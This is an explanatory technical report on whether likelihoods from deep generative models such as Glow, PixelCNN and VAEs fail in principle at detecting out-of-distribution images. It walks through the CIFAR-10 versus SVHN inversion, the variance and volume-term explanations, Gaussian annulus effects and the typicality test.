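# Do high-dimensional likelihoods fail in principle at detecting out-of-distribution data?

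## Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that neural networks trained to model photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was "a fundamental limitation of high-dimensional likelihoods" or a flaw that better models would not have.

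A network that sorts photographs into ten classes will put any input into one of the ten, often with high confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues cite earlier work in which rotating a handwritten digit led a network to confidently classify it as a different digit. Inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution data. One way to catch OOD data is to train a second network, a deep generative model, to represent the distribution of the training data. This model gives each input a density or probability, called the input's likelihood and usually stated as a logarithm. If the likelihood is very low, the system declines to classify the input. The 2018 result is a likelihood inversion, in which the model gives OOD data higher likelihood than in-distribution test data, the images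 from the familiar collection that the researchers held back from training.

### Density and probability

A density is not a probability, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. Suppose the heights of adults in some population follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.75 metres and a standard deviation of 0.07 metres. The probability that someone is exactly 1.75 metres tall is zero. The curve gives probability per metre, which is 5.7 at the mean. Multiplying this density by the width of a narrow interval around the mean gives the probability of a height in that interval. For the centimetre centred on the mean, this is 5.7 × 0.01 = 0.057, or about 6%. A density can exceed 1 because only the total area under the curve has to equal 1, so a narrow curve must be tall. The density also depends on the unit of measurement, so the same heights expressed in centimetres have a peak density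 of 0.057.

An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. Density in that space is probability per unit of volume. Because volume multiplies across dimensions, density values become extremely large or small, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. A distribution's entropy is the average negative log-density of its own samples, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. For data spread evenly over an interval of width *w*, the density is 1/*w* and the entropy is log *w*, which increases with the width.

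### What training does and does not pin down

Most deep generative models learn by maximum likelihood: an optimizer adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to make the average log-likelihood of the training examples as high as it can, or as high as it can make some tractable stand-in. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the true distribution *p*\* to the model, which is the average log-ratio of the one density to the other, taken under the first:

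$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\log p^*(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=-H(p^*)-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Because the entropy *H*(*p*\*) does not depend on *θ*, any change in *θ* that raises the average log-likelihood of real data lowers the divergence, which reaches zero only if the two distributions are equal.

Both averages are taken over *p*\*, so regions outside its support (the region where its density is non-zero) contribute nothing. The training objective constrains the model there only indirectly, because total probability must be 1. This limits how much probability the model can put outside the support, but the density can still be high if the region is small. Suppose the true data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and a model puts 99.9% of its probability evenly on that interval and the remaining 0.1% evenly on a sliver from 5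 to 5.0001. The KL divergence is log(1/0.999), about 0.001, which is an excellent fit. But the model's density on the sliver is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, about ten times its density on the data.

A model's estimation error is the difference between the density it has learned and the true density of the data. Where the data do not determine the answer, the network's behaviour depends on its inductive bias, which is the tendency of its architecture or training method to favour some solutions over others.

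### The models

Four families of model come up repeatedly.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, takes the values of an image in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual values gives the exact likelihood of the whole image under the model.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) represents each image with a compact code, and a network called the decoder turns codes into images. Computing the exact likelihood of an image would require summing over every code that might have produced it, which is infeasible. Instead, a second network identifies plausible codes, and the model uses these to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

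A normalizing flow maps inputs invertibly to simple noise, usually a standard Gaussian, and computes an exact likelihood from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_x(x)=\log p_z\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The latent term, on the left of the sum, is the log-density of the noise at the point where the input lands. The volume term is the log-determinant of the map's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) and measures how much the map stretches space around the input. In the heights example, the map *z* = (*x* − 1.75)/0.07 turns heights into standard Gaussian noise. At the mean, the latent density is 0.40 and the map stretches distances by 1/0.07 ≈ 14.3. Their product is the density of 5.7 from before.

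Without some special structure, the determinant for an image would take far too much computation. Many flows get this structure from coupling layers, which copy half of the values unchanged and feed that half to a network. The network's outputs then scale and shift the other half. Because the same scales and shifts can be recomputed from the copied half, the step is invertible, and its volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Glow, the flow that appears most often in this literature, stacks many such layers. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version small enough for a single graphics processor.

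A diffusion model learns to remove noise by predicting the random noise added to its training data at many strengths. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) explains that this training yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood. It also explains that one can compute the log-likelihood to any accuracy, given enough computation, by replacing the random denoising process with a deterministic path from data to noise and adding up the change in volume along it. The log-likelihood computed this way has the same two parts as a flow's.

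### The pictures and the yardsticks

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 values. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of buildings, in the same format. FashionMNIST contains images of clothing and MNIST contains handwritten digits, both in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. Researchers pair datasets with the same number of values per image because a density per unit of 784-dimensional volume is not comparable to one per unit of 3,072-dimensional volume. The paired datasets still differ in input complexity, meaning how much detail an input holds, which people often measure by its compressed file size. An image of a digit on a plain wall usually compresses to fewer bytes than one of a dog on grass.

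Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of input values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. If a model gives a four-value picture a probability of 1/4096, which is 2⁻¹², the score is 12/4 = 3. A model that treated all pixel values from 0 to 255 as equally likely would score 8. Small differences in this score correspond to very large likelihood ratios. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored SVHN about one bit per dimension better than the CIFAR-10 test photographs, and one bit in each of 3,072 dimensions is a factor of 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits.

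Average likelihoods can hide a lot of overlap, so later work mostly reports AUROC. For a likelihood test, this is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input. Suppose three familiar images have log-likelihoods of −10, −12 and −15, and two unfamiliar ones have −11 and −20. The familiar image scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 is an inversion. If the AUROC is 0.1 on one kind of OOD data, treating high likelihood as the sign of OOD data raises it to 0.9. But this helps only if that kind of data is known in advance, and the reversed rule fails on every kind of OOD data for which the ordinary rule works.

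### Bishop's rule

The idea of using density this way is much older than the models. Christopher Bishop wrote *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) when companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel input as an important source of error, gave a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and demonstrated it on a network that monitored the flow of oil through pipelines carrying several substances at once. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) restates the rule as estimating the density of the training data, picking a threshold, and flagging any input whose density falls below it. The threshold is often set so that 95% of the distribution's probability lies above it.

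Flagging inputs whose density falls below a threshold seemed safe for several reasons. Intuitively, low density means few training examples nearby, so the classifier has had little to learn from there. The threshold also fixes the rate of false alarms in advance. If 95% of the probability lies above it, about one familiar input in twenty is flagged. Finally, the rule accepts the smallest region that holds the required probability, which leaves the most room outside for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Le Lan and Dinh point out that there are infinitely many ways to choose a region that holds 95% of a distribution. With a standard Gaussian, one could keep everything between −1.96 and 1.96, everything below 1.64, or even everything except a thin strip around zero, where the density is highest. Thresholding the density picks the first. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, no other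 rule does better, because the density then ranks inputs exactly as a comparison with a uniform background would.

Engineers used the approach too. In *Novelty detection in jet engines*, Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues called the density of the training data the best statistical description of normality, and set out to model the vibration spectra of engines this way. They planned to fit densities to features extracted from the measurements, using classical tools such as mixtures of Gaussians. Deep generative models appeared to extend the same method to raw images. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a panel at a 2017 workshop on Bayesian methods was still recommending the method.

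None of these reasons lets us predict where unfamiliar data will fall. The 95% threshold controls only the rate of false alarms, and how many unfamiliar inputs the rule misses depends on what those inputs are.

### Three readings of the open question

Nalisnick and colleagues raised the possibility of a fundamental limit, but also suggested that "better inductive biases, optimization procedures, or uncertainty quantification" might be needed. Later explanations overlap and do not always address the same question. This report groups them into three readings according to what would have to change for the likelihood test to work. The grouping is for exposition and does not come from the literature. An inversion on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is, by itself, compatible with all three.

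On the *exact-density reading*, no improvement to the model would help, because the true density of the training data would itself favour the unfamiliar inputs. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, gives a very simple example. Familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1; unfamiliar data follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The familiar density is higher at 0 than at 1 (0.40 against 0.24), yet the unfamiliar density is ten times the familiar one at 0 and practically zero at 1. Both densities are known exactly, so estimation error cannot be the cause. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) uses a nearly identical pair of Gaussians to argue that the 2018 result was never a paradox. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the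 related observation that a model's samples need not fall where its density is highest. Le Lan and Dinh hold that the problem persists with perfect density models and in low dimensions as well as high. If they are right, high dimensionality is not the main cause.

Theorems and constructed distributions are the natural evidence for this reading, because their true density is known. But they show only that an exact density *can* fail to detect out-of-distribution data. The reading also requires some reason to believe that photographs and house numbers are related in the same way as the two Gaussians, which is harder to find because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

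On the *estimation reading*, the exact density would detect out-of-distribution data. Hardly any photograph of a horse or a truck could be mistaken for a close-up of a house number, so the true density of CIFAR-10 at an SVHN image should be close to zero, and a model that assigns a high density there is wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the inversions to this kind of misestimation, which may or may not be fixable. The estimation reading adds that it is not fixable in thousands of dimensions, because no learner with a feasible amount of data and computation gets the density right where it matters. The best evidence would be experiments on artificial data with a known density, if the true density separated the two collections while one learned density after another failed to, or proofs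 that the number of examples required becomes infeasible as dimension grows. It would also be a clue if models that fit the training data equally well gave very different likelihoods to house numbers, because that would mean the data had not determined those likelihoods.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which out-distributions are relevant. Because this applies to every score, "failing in principle" cannot sensibly mean failing against some conceivable out-distribution. The more useful question is whether likelihoods detect the kinds of unfamiliar data that people want to catch.

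On the *design reading*, models could learn the density well enough, but particular architectures or training methods prevent them from doing so. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2020 paper by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, makes this case for flows built from coupling layers. It reports that such flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and generic transformations that are not specific to the training images, and that changing the coupling layers can push a flow towards learning the content of the images. Testing the design reading requires changing the network or its training, while keeping the data and the likelihood score the same, to see whether the inversion goes away. It should also go away on OOD collections that played no part in choosing the change, since a network tuned until it rejects house numbers may only have learned to assign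 low likelihood to simple pictures. Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, because Nalisnick and colleagues found the inversion in PixelCNN and in a VAE, neither of which depends on them. The design reading therefore needs either a fault that all these models share or several faults that happen to produce the same result.

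## The first measurements on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and another on the clothing images in FashionMNIST. They scored the first model on test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the second on test images from FashionMNIST and MNIST. Both models showed the inversion, giving higher likelihoods on average to images from the dataset they weren't trained on. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, where a lower score means a higher likelihood.

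| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data | Glow trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| In-distribution test images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD test images | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| The same OOD images, under a Glow trained on their own collection | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| A constant image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

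The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test photographs is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 values, this is about 3,300 bits per image, or 2,290 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For the greyscale pair, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension over 784 values, or about 880 bits per image.

Overfitting cannot account for a gap of this size, because the first model scores its training photographs only 0.078 bits better than the test photographs, about a fourteenth of the gap to SVHN. The histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images are not distorting the average. The scaled-down network modelled CIFAR-10 nearly as well as the full-size Glow (3.46 bits against 3.35). Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the better score throughout.

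The fourth row shows that a Glow trained on SVHN encodes house numbers at 2.057 bits per value, and the CIFAR-10 model uses only a third of a bit more. Photographs take 3.464 bits per value even under the model trained on photographs. House numbers therefore take 1.4 fewer bits per value than photographs when each collection has its own model, and using the wrong model for house numbers adds too few bits to make up the difference.

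In the last two rows, a uniform grey image scores far better than any real dataset, while random pixels score 15.773, almost twice the 8 bits of uniform guessing. The researchers note that earlier work had already found generative models that give their highest likelihoods to constant inputs. A likelihood threshold therefore rejects random noise but would accept a blank image.

### Other datasets and other models

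The inversion also appeared with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave SVHN higher likelihood than held-out portraits. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, gave higher likelihood than held-out ImageNet images to SVHN, by a wide margin, and to CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, by a modest one. RealNVP, an older flow, behaved like Glow. A PixelCNN and a VAE also showed the inversion on both of the original pairs, though Nalisnick and colleagues published only histograms for these two models.

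The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood than house numbers, as Bishop's rule requires, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives images of clothing lower likelihood than digits.

Other groups reported related failures at about the same time. In *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), Choi, Jang and Alemi found the inversion with their own Glow models. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that a strong density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, and they reduced the problem by training on auxiliary outliers.

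The third report is weaker evidence for an inversion. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) chose each detector's threshold using one collection of outliers and measured its accuracy on another. Thresholding the likelihood of PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, gave low accuracy on average and did worse than guessing in some settings. But SVHN was not among their datasets, and a threshold tuned to one kind of outlier can fail on another without any inversion. Shafaei et al. suspected that the network's estimates become unreliable far from the training data. They assumed that a perfect density estimator could solve the problem, which Le Lan and Dinh denied three years later.

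Later papers measured the overlap between the datasets. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) reported an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A random CIFAR-10 photograph therefore scored higher than a random SVHN house number about one time in sixteen. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) gives figures for a VAE.

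| Training data | OOD data | Model | AUROC of the likelihood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.064 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | VAE | 0.081 | *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.990 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Glow | 0.914 | Morningstar and colleagues |
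| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Glow | 0.756 | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.520 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | Glow | 0.505 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | VAE | 0.931 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | VAE | 0.423 | Choi and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | VAE | 0.161 | *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* |

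Independent measurements on CIFAR-10 against SVHN agree closely, even across two model families, but results from VAEs trained on FashionMNIST vary widely. One VAE detects handwritten digits well, another does slightly worse than guessing, and a third shows a strong inversion. The outcome for this pair evidently depends on how the researchers built and trained the model, which fits the estimation and design readings better than the exact-density one.

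Choi and colleagues traced their own poor result to the VAE's score, which mostly measures how well the decoder reproduces each pixel. Their model reproduced clothing properly and turned digits into barely recognisable smudges, yet the pixel errors were about the same size. Retraining with more weight on reconstruction fixed the detection. The results in the table are not strictly comparable, because Choi and colleagues' decoder treated each pixel as a binary variable, while Nalisnick and colleagues used one that gives a probability to every possible pixel value, and the two kinds of decoder estimate different quantities.

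Glow's likelihood barely distinguishes photographs from the same photographs turned upside down, with an AUROC of 0.505. Flipping an image leaves its colours and the contrast between neighbouring pixels unchanged, so a model that had learned mainly such local statistics would assign similar likelihoods to both versions.

### A flaw in the SVHN test set

One of the figures above looks better than it should because the official training and test images of SVHN do not come from the same distribution. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) reported this in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features that a pretrained classifier computes for two sets of images. The distance between two random subsets of the SVHN training images, 10,000 in each, was 3.3. Between a subset of the training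 images and a subset of the test images, it was 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

SVHN's test images seem to be simpler than its training images. When Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a VAE on SVHN, both assigned higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images. After the researchers pooled the two sets, shuffled them and split them again, the training images had the higher likelihoods, as is usual. Classifiers perform about equally well on either split, which may be why nobody had noticed the difference.

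The mismatch affects any comparison in which SVHN is the in-distribution data. The SVHN test images are easier than the training images, which makes both the 0.990 in the table and the 2.057 bits of the Glow trained on SVHN look better than they should. The asymmetry between the two datasets is therefore probably real but overstated, and the parallel asymmetry between MNIST and FashionMNIST does not depend on SVHN. The mismatch does not remove the inversion, because the SVHN test images are unfamiliar to a model trained on CIFAR-10 whether or not they match the SVHN training images. The gap might shrink a little with the harder split.

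### Which part of the likelihood is responsible

Nalisnick and colleagues also examined the latent and volume terms of Glow's log-likelihood separately. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as one would hope, but the volume term was higher for SVHN by enough to outweigh that difference.

There were already other reasons to suspect the volume term. Maximising it trains the network to stretch space around the training images, which makes its output more sensitive to small changes in the input. Designers of other networks have long added penalties to reduce this sensitivity. The term's possible size also grows with dimension. If the map stretches no distance by more than a factor *L*, the volume term in *D* dimensions is at most *D* log *L*, while the maximum of a Gaussian latent term with variance *σ*² is −(*D*/2) log 2π*σ*².

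The researchers illustrated this by copying the coordinates of a two-dimensional toy dataset until it had up to 100 dimensions. The gap between the two terms grew as the number of dimensions rose. But copied coordinates can be predicted almost perfectly from one another, so the simulation doesn't separate the effect of high dimension from that of redundancy. The released code for Glow uses a different formula for the scales, which means a coupling layer can only shrink space. With that formula, the volume term stopped growing, but the inversion remained.

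To isolate the volume term, they built a constant-volume Glow. Its coupling layers shift values without scaling them, so volume changes only through the linear mixing of colour channels, which is identical for every image. The volume term therefore adds the same constant to every score and cannot affect the ranking. SVHN still received the higher likelihood.

The volume term accounts for the inversion in an ordinary Glow, but the inversion persists in the constant-volume model. There, the whole difference has to come from the latent term, which was slightly higher for CIFAR-10 in the ordinary Glow. Choi and colleagues take the inversion to imply that a flow maps house numbers closer to the centre of its Gaussian than photographs. That follows when the volume is constant, but in the ordinary Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN has the lower latent term and so lies slightly further out.

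### The variance argument

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Let *p* be the model's density, *p*\* the distribution of CIFAR-10 and *q* that of SVHN. There is an inversion on average when

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]>0$$

The first step replaces log *p* with its quadratic approximation around some point *x*₀, where *g* is the slope and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature:

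$$\log p(x)\approx\log p(x_0)+g^{\top}(x-x_0)+\tfrac12(x-x_0)^{\top}H(x-x_0)$$

Averaging this over each collection and subtracting cancels the constant. What remains depends only on the means *μ* of the two collections and on their spreads Σ around *x*₀:

$$\Delta\approx g^{\top}(\mu_q-\mu_{p^*})+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

If the two collections have the same mean and *x*₀ is that mean, the slope term vanishes and the Σs become ordinary covariance matrices. In one dimension, if log *p* peaks near the mean, a collection that stays close to the peak has a higher average log *p* than one that spreads farther from it.

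For the constant-volume Glow, the volume term has no curvature, so *H* comes entirely from the latent Gaussian. The derivation also treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, meaning that it ignores correlations between pixels. This gives

$$\Delta\approx-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\left(V_c^{\text{SVHN}}-V_c^{\text{CIFAR}}\right)$$

Here *σ*² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, *α*<sub>c</sub> is a number that depends on the network's weights, and *V*<sub>c</sub> is the sum of the variances at all 1,024 pixel positions in colour channel *c*, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Nalisnick and colleagues measured 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the three channels of SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Substituting these,

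$$\Delta\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts an inversion for any weights, except in degenerate cases. Replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave density, such as the Laplace or logistic (densities whose logarithm never curves upwards), does not change the sign. In the researchers' summary, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance.

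Several observations fit this formula. Of the datasets compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, and the model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to datasets with lower variance. Moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey reduces their variance, and this raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Because the model's weights do not affect the sign, the formula predicts that SVHN will get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 even in a model trained on SVHN, as observed. The formula is also consistent with the gap changing little during training and remaining almost the same when five Glow models were averaged.

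However, the analysis relies on strong assumptions. The means of the two datasets are close but not equal. In the worst of the 3,072 dimensions they differ by just under 38 brightness levels, compared with a standard deviation of about 58 for an SVHN pixel. The approximation is accurate only near the mean image, but a typical CIFAR-10 pixel lies about a quarter of the full brightness range from its mean. Ignoring correlations between pixels discards most of an image's structure, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. The analysis also sets the second derivatives of the map to zero by treating the shifts in the coupling layers as fixed, but a neural network computes each shift from the other half of the values, so the map generally has curvature. The claim that the sign holds for any weights is justified only if that curvature can be neglected.

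### A test with faint noise

In April 2026, Lu, Hao and Chen reported an experiment in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that challenges the variance argument. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, reproduced the inversion, and then added a small amount of Gaussian noise to the SVHN test images. The likelihoods of the noisy SVHN images fell below those of the CIFAR-10 images, even though the noise had raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

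The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, which cannot be right if the other figures are correct. Independent noise adds its variance to that of the pixels, so a noise variance of 0.0064 would have raised the SVHN variance to about 0.0566. The reported increase is 0.00004, which is 0.0064 squared to the precision given. The figure of 0.0064 therefore fits a standard deviation, equal to about 1.6 brightness levels out of 256, which is hardly visible.

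The strength of the test depends on whether 0.0064 is the standard deviation of the noise or its variance. The two collections differ in variance by 0.0124. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 closes about 0.3% of that difference, so if variance alone explained the inversion, the inversion should have survived almost unchanged. Noise with a variance of 0.0064 would have closed about half of the difference. SVHN would still have had the smaller variance, but the variance argument would have predicted a large drop in the likelihood gap.

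On the more plausible reading, then, channel variances do not explain the likelihoods in this model. Lu and colleagues conclude that any local second-order expansion is too coarse, but their experiment does not support a claim that broad. Noise spreads an image equally in every direction, including directions in which natural images barely vary, such as the difference between two adjacent pixels on a plain wall. If the log-density is very steep in those directions, a tiny amount of noise can greatly lower the likelihood. The general formula with *H* and Σ can account for this, but not once the covariances are assumed to be diagonal. The tested model was also an ordinary Glow, in which the volume term varies and almost entirely determines how the model ranks CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues derived their explicit result only for constant volume, and the noise experiment undermines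 their use of the same idea to interpret their ordinary models.

Part of the drop would occur under any model. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 levels has an entropy of about 2.8 bits per value, so no density can average fewer bits than that on the noisy images. Clean SVHN images averaged 2.389 bits in the 2018 experiment, so this noise is enough to raise the score substantially, even though it barely changes the pixel variance. This 2.8-bit minimum is still below the photographs' 3.464 bits, so it does not account for the full reversal.

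In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues already regarded their expansion as a crude approximation, and they did not claim to have found a "pathology in deep generative models". Their models seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of the content of the images. They also pointed to concurrent work that had detected unfamiliar images in two other ways. Choi and Jang had replaced the likelihood with a different score, while Hendrycks and colleagues had kept the likelihood and changed the training. Nalisnick and colleagues inferred from these two results together that the problem "may be a fundamental limitation", although the second result is hard to reconcile with a limit on likelihoods as such.

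## How an exact density can still favour unfamiliar data

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned high likelihood to images of house numbers, but it never generated images that looked like them. To explain this, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that in thousands of dimensions, a distribution can have its highest density in a region where almost none of its samples fall. If so, a model could match the distribution of its training data exactly and still give unfamiliar inputs a higher density.

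### Where the samples of a Gaussian fall

Let *P* be the standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac12\|x\|^2-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

which is highest at the origin. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of *d* independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean *d* and variance 2*d*. The distance itself is therefore close to √*d*, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in any large number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions √*d* is 55.4, and nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin. Almost none lie near the origin, even though the density there is higher by a factor of about *e*¹⁵³⁶.

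Volume explains this. Moving from distance 1 to distance 2 lowers the density by a factor of 4.5, but a thin shell at distance 2 has 2³⁰⁷¹ times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 1. The two effects balance at about √*d*, a result called the Gaussian annulus theorem. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate it with a Gaussian centred on a uniform grey image, which has the highest density of all even though no sample resembles it.

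Now let the unfamiliar data follow *Q*, a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.9. Its samples lie in a shell of radius 0.9√*d*, which is 49.9 in 3,072 dimensions. This shell is inside *P*'s and therefore closer to the peak of *P*'s density. The average squared distance from the centre is *d* for *P* and 0.81*d* for *Q*, so *Q*'s samples have a higher average log-density under *P* than *P*'s own samples do, by ½(*d* − 0.81*d*) = 0.095*d* nats.

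The AUROC is the chance that a random sample of *P* lies closer to the origin than a random sample of *Q*. Samples of *Q* lie closer on average, and the gap in mean squared distance grows in proportion to *d*. The variation between samples grows only with √*d*, so the AUROC falls towards zero.

| Dimensions | Average advantage of *Q* under *P*'s density (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
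| 10 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 0.0004 |
| 3,072 | 292 | a few in a billion |

These scores come from the exact density of *P*, yet in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the likelihood test ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. The AUROC is already below 0.5 in one dimension, so high dimension enlarges this inversion but doesn't create it. The two shells barely overlap in 3,072 dimensions, so a rule that flagged inputs with either too high or too low a density would separate the two distributions almost perfectly.

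### The typicality test

That two-sided rule is the idea behind the typicality test. Information theorists define the typical set of a distribution through its entropy *H*(*p*). A sequence of *N* inputs is typical, to within a small tolerance *ε*, if

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log p(x_n)-H(p)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

As *N* grows, the average negative log-density of *N* independent samples converges to the entropy. For large enough *N*, a sequence of samples is therefore typical with probability greater than 1 − *ε*. For a single sample from the standard Gaussian, the condition for typicality becomes ½|*d* − ‖*x*‖²| ≤ *ε*, which describes a shell around radius √*d*. One sample is enough here because the log-density is a sum over *d* independent coordinates, so a large *d* has the same effect as a large *N* in the general theorem.

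Nalisnick and colleagues apply the definition to a batch of *M* test images. They average the negative log-likelihoods in the batch and measure how far this average is from the model's entropy. Since a deep model's entropy has no formula, they estimate it by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, they take 5,000 held-out images from the familiar collection, resample 50 batches of size *M*, and use the 99th percentile of the resulting distances. A batch whose distance exceeds the threshold counts as OOD, whether its likelihood is too low or too high.

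The table shows the percentage of OOD batches that the test detected. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of familiar batches in these settings.

| Model and training data | OOD data | *M* = 2 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
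| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |

With ten images per batch, the test detects the original inversion every time. However, a batch helps only if all its images come from the same source, and a system that checks one photograph at a time has no batch. Later work often uses the single-input version, which scores an image by the distance between its log-likelihood and the average on held-out data. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes this score, and *SCOPED* (2025) applies the single-input idea to diffusion models.

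Much of the improvement comes from treating high likelihood as suspicious. An ordinary *t*-test for a difference between mean log-likelihoods performed about as well. It detected 44% of SVHN batches at *M* = 2 and all of them at *M* = 10.

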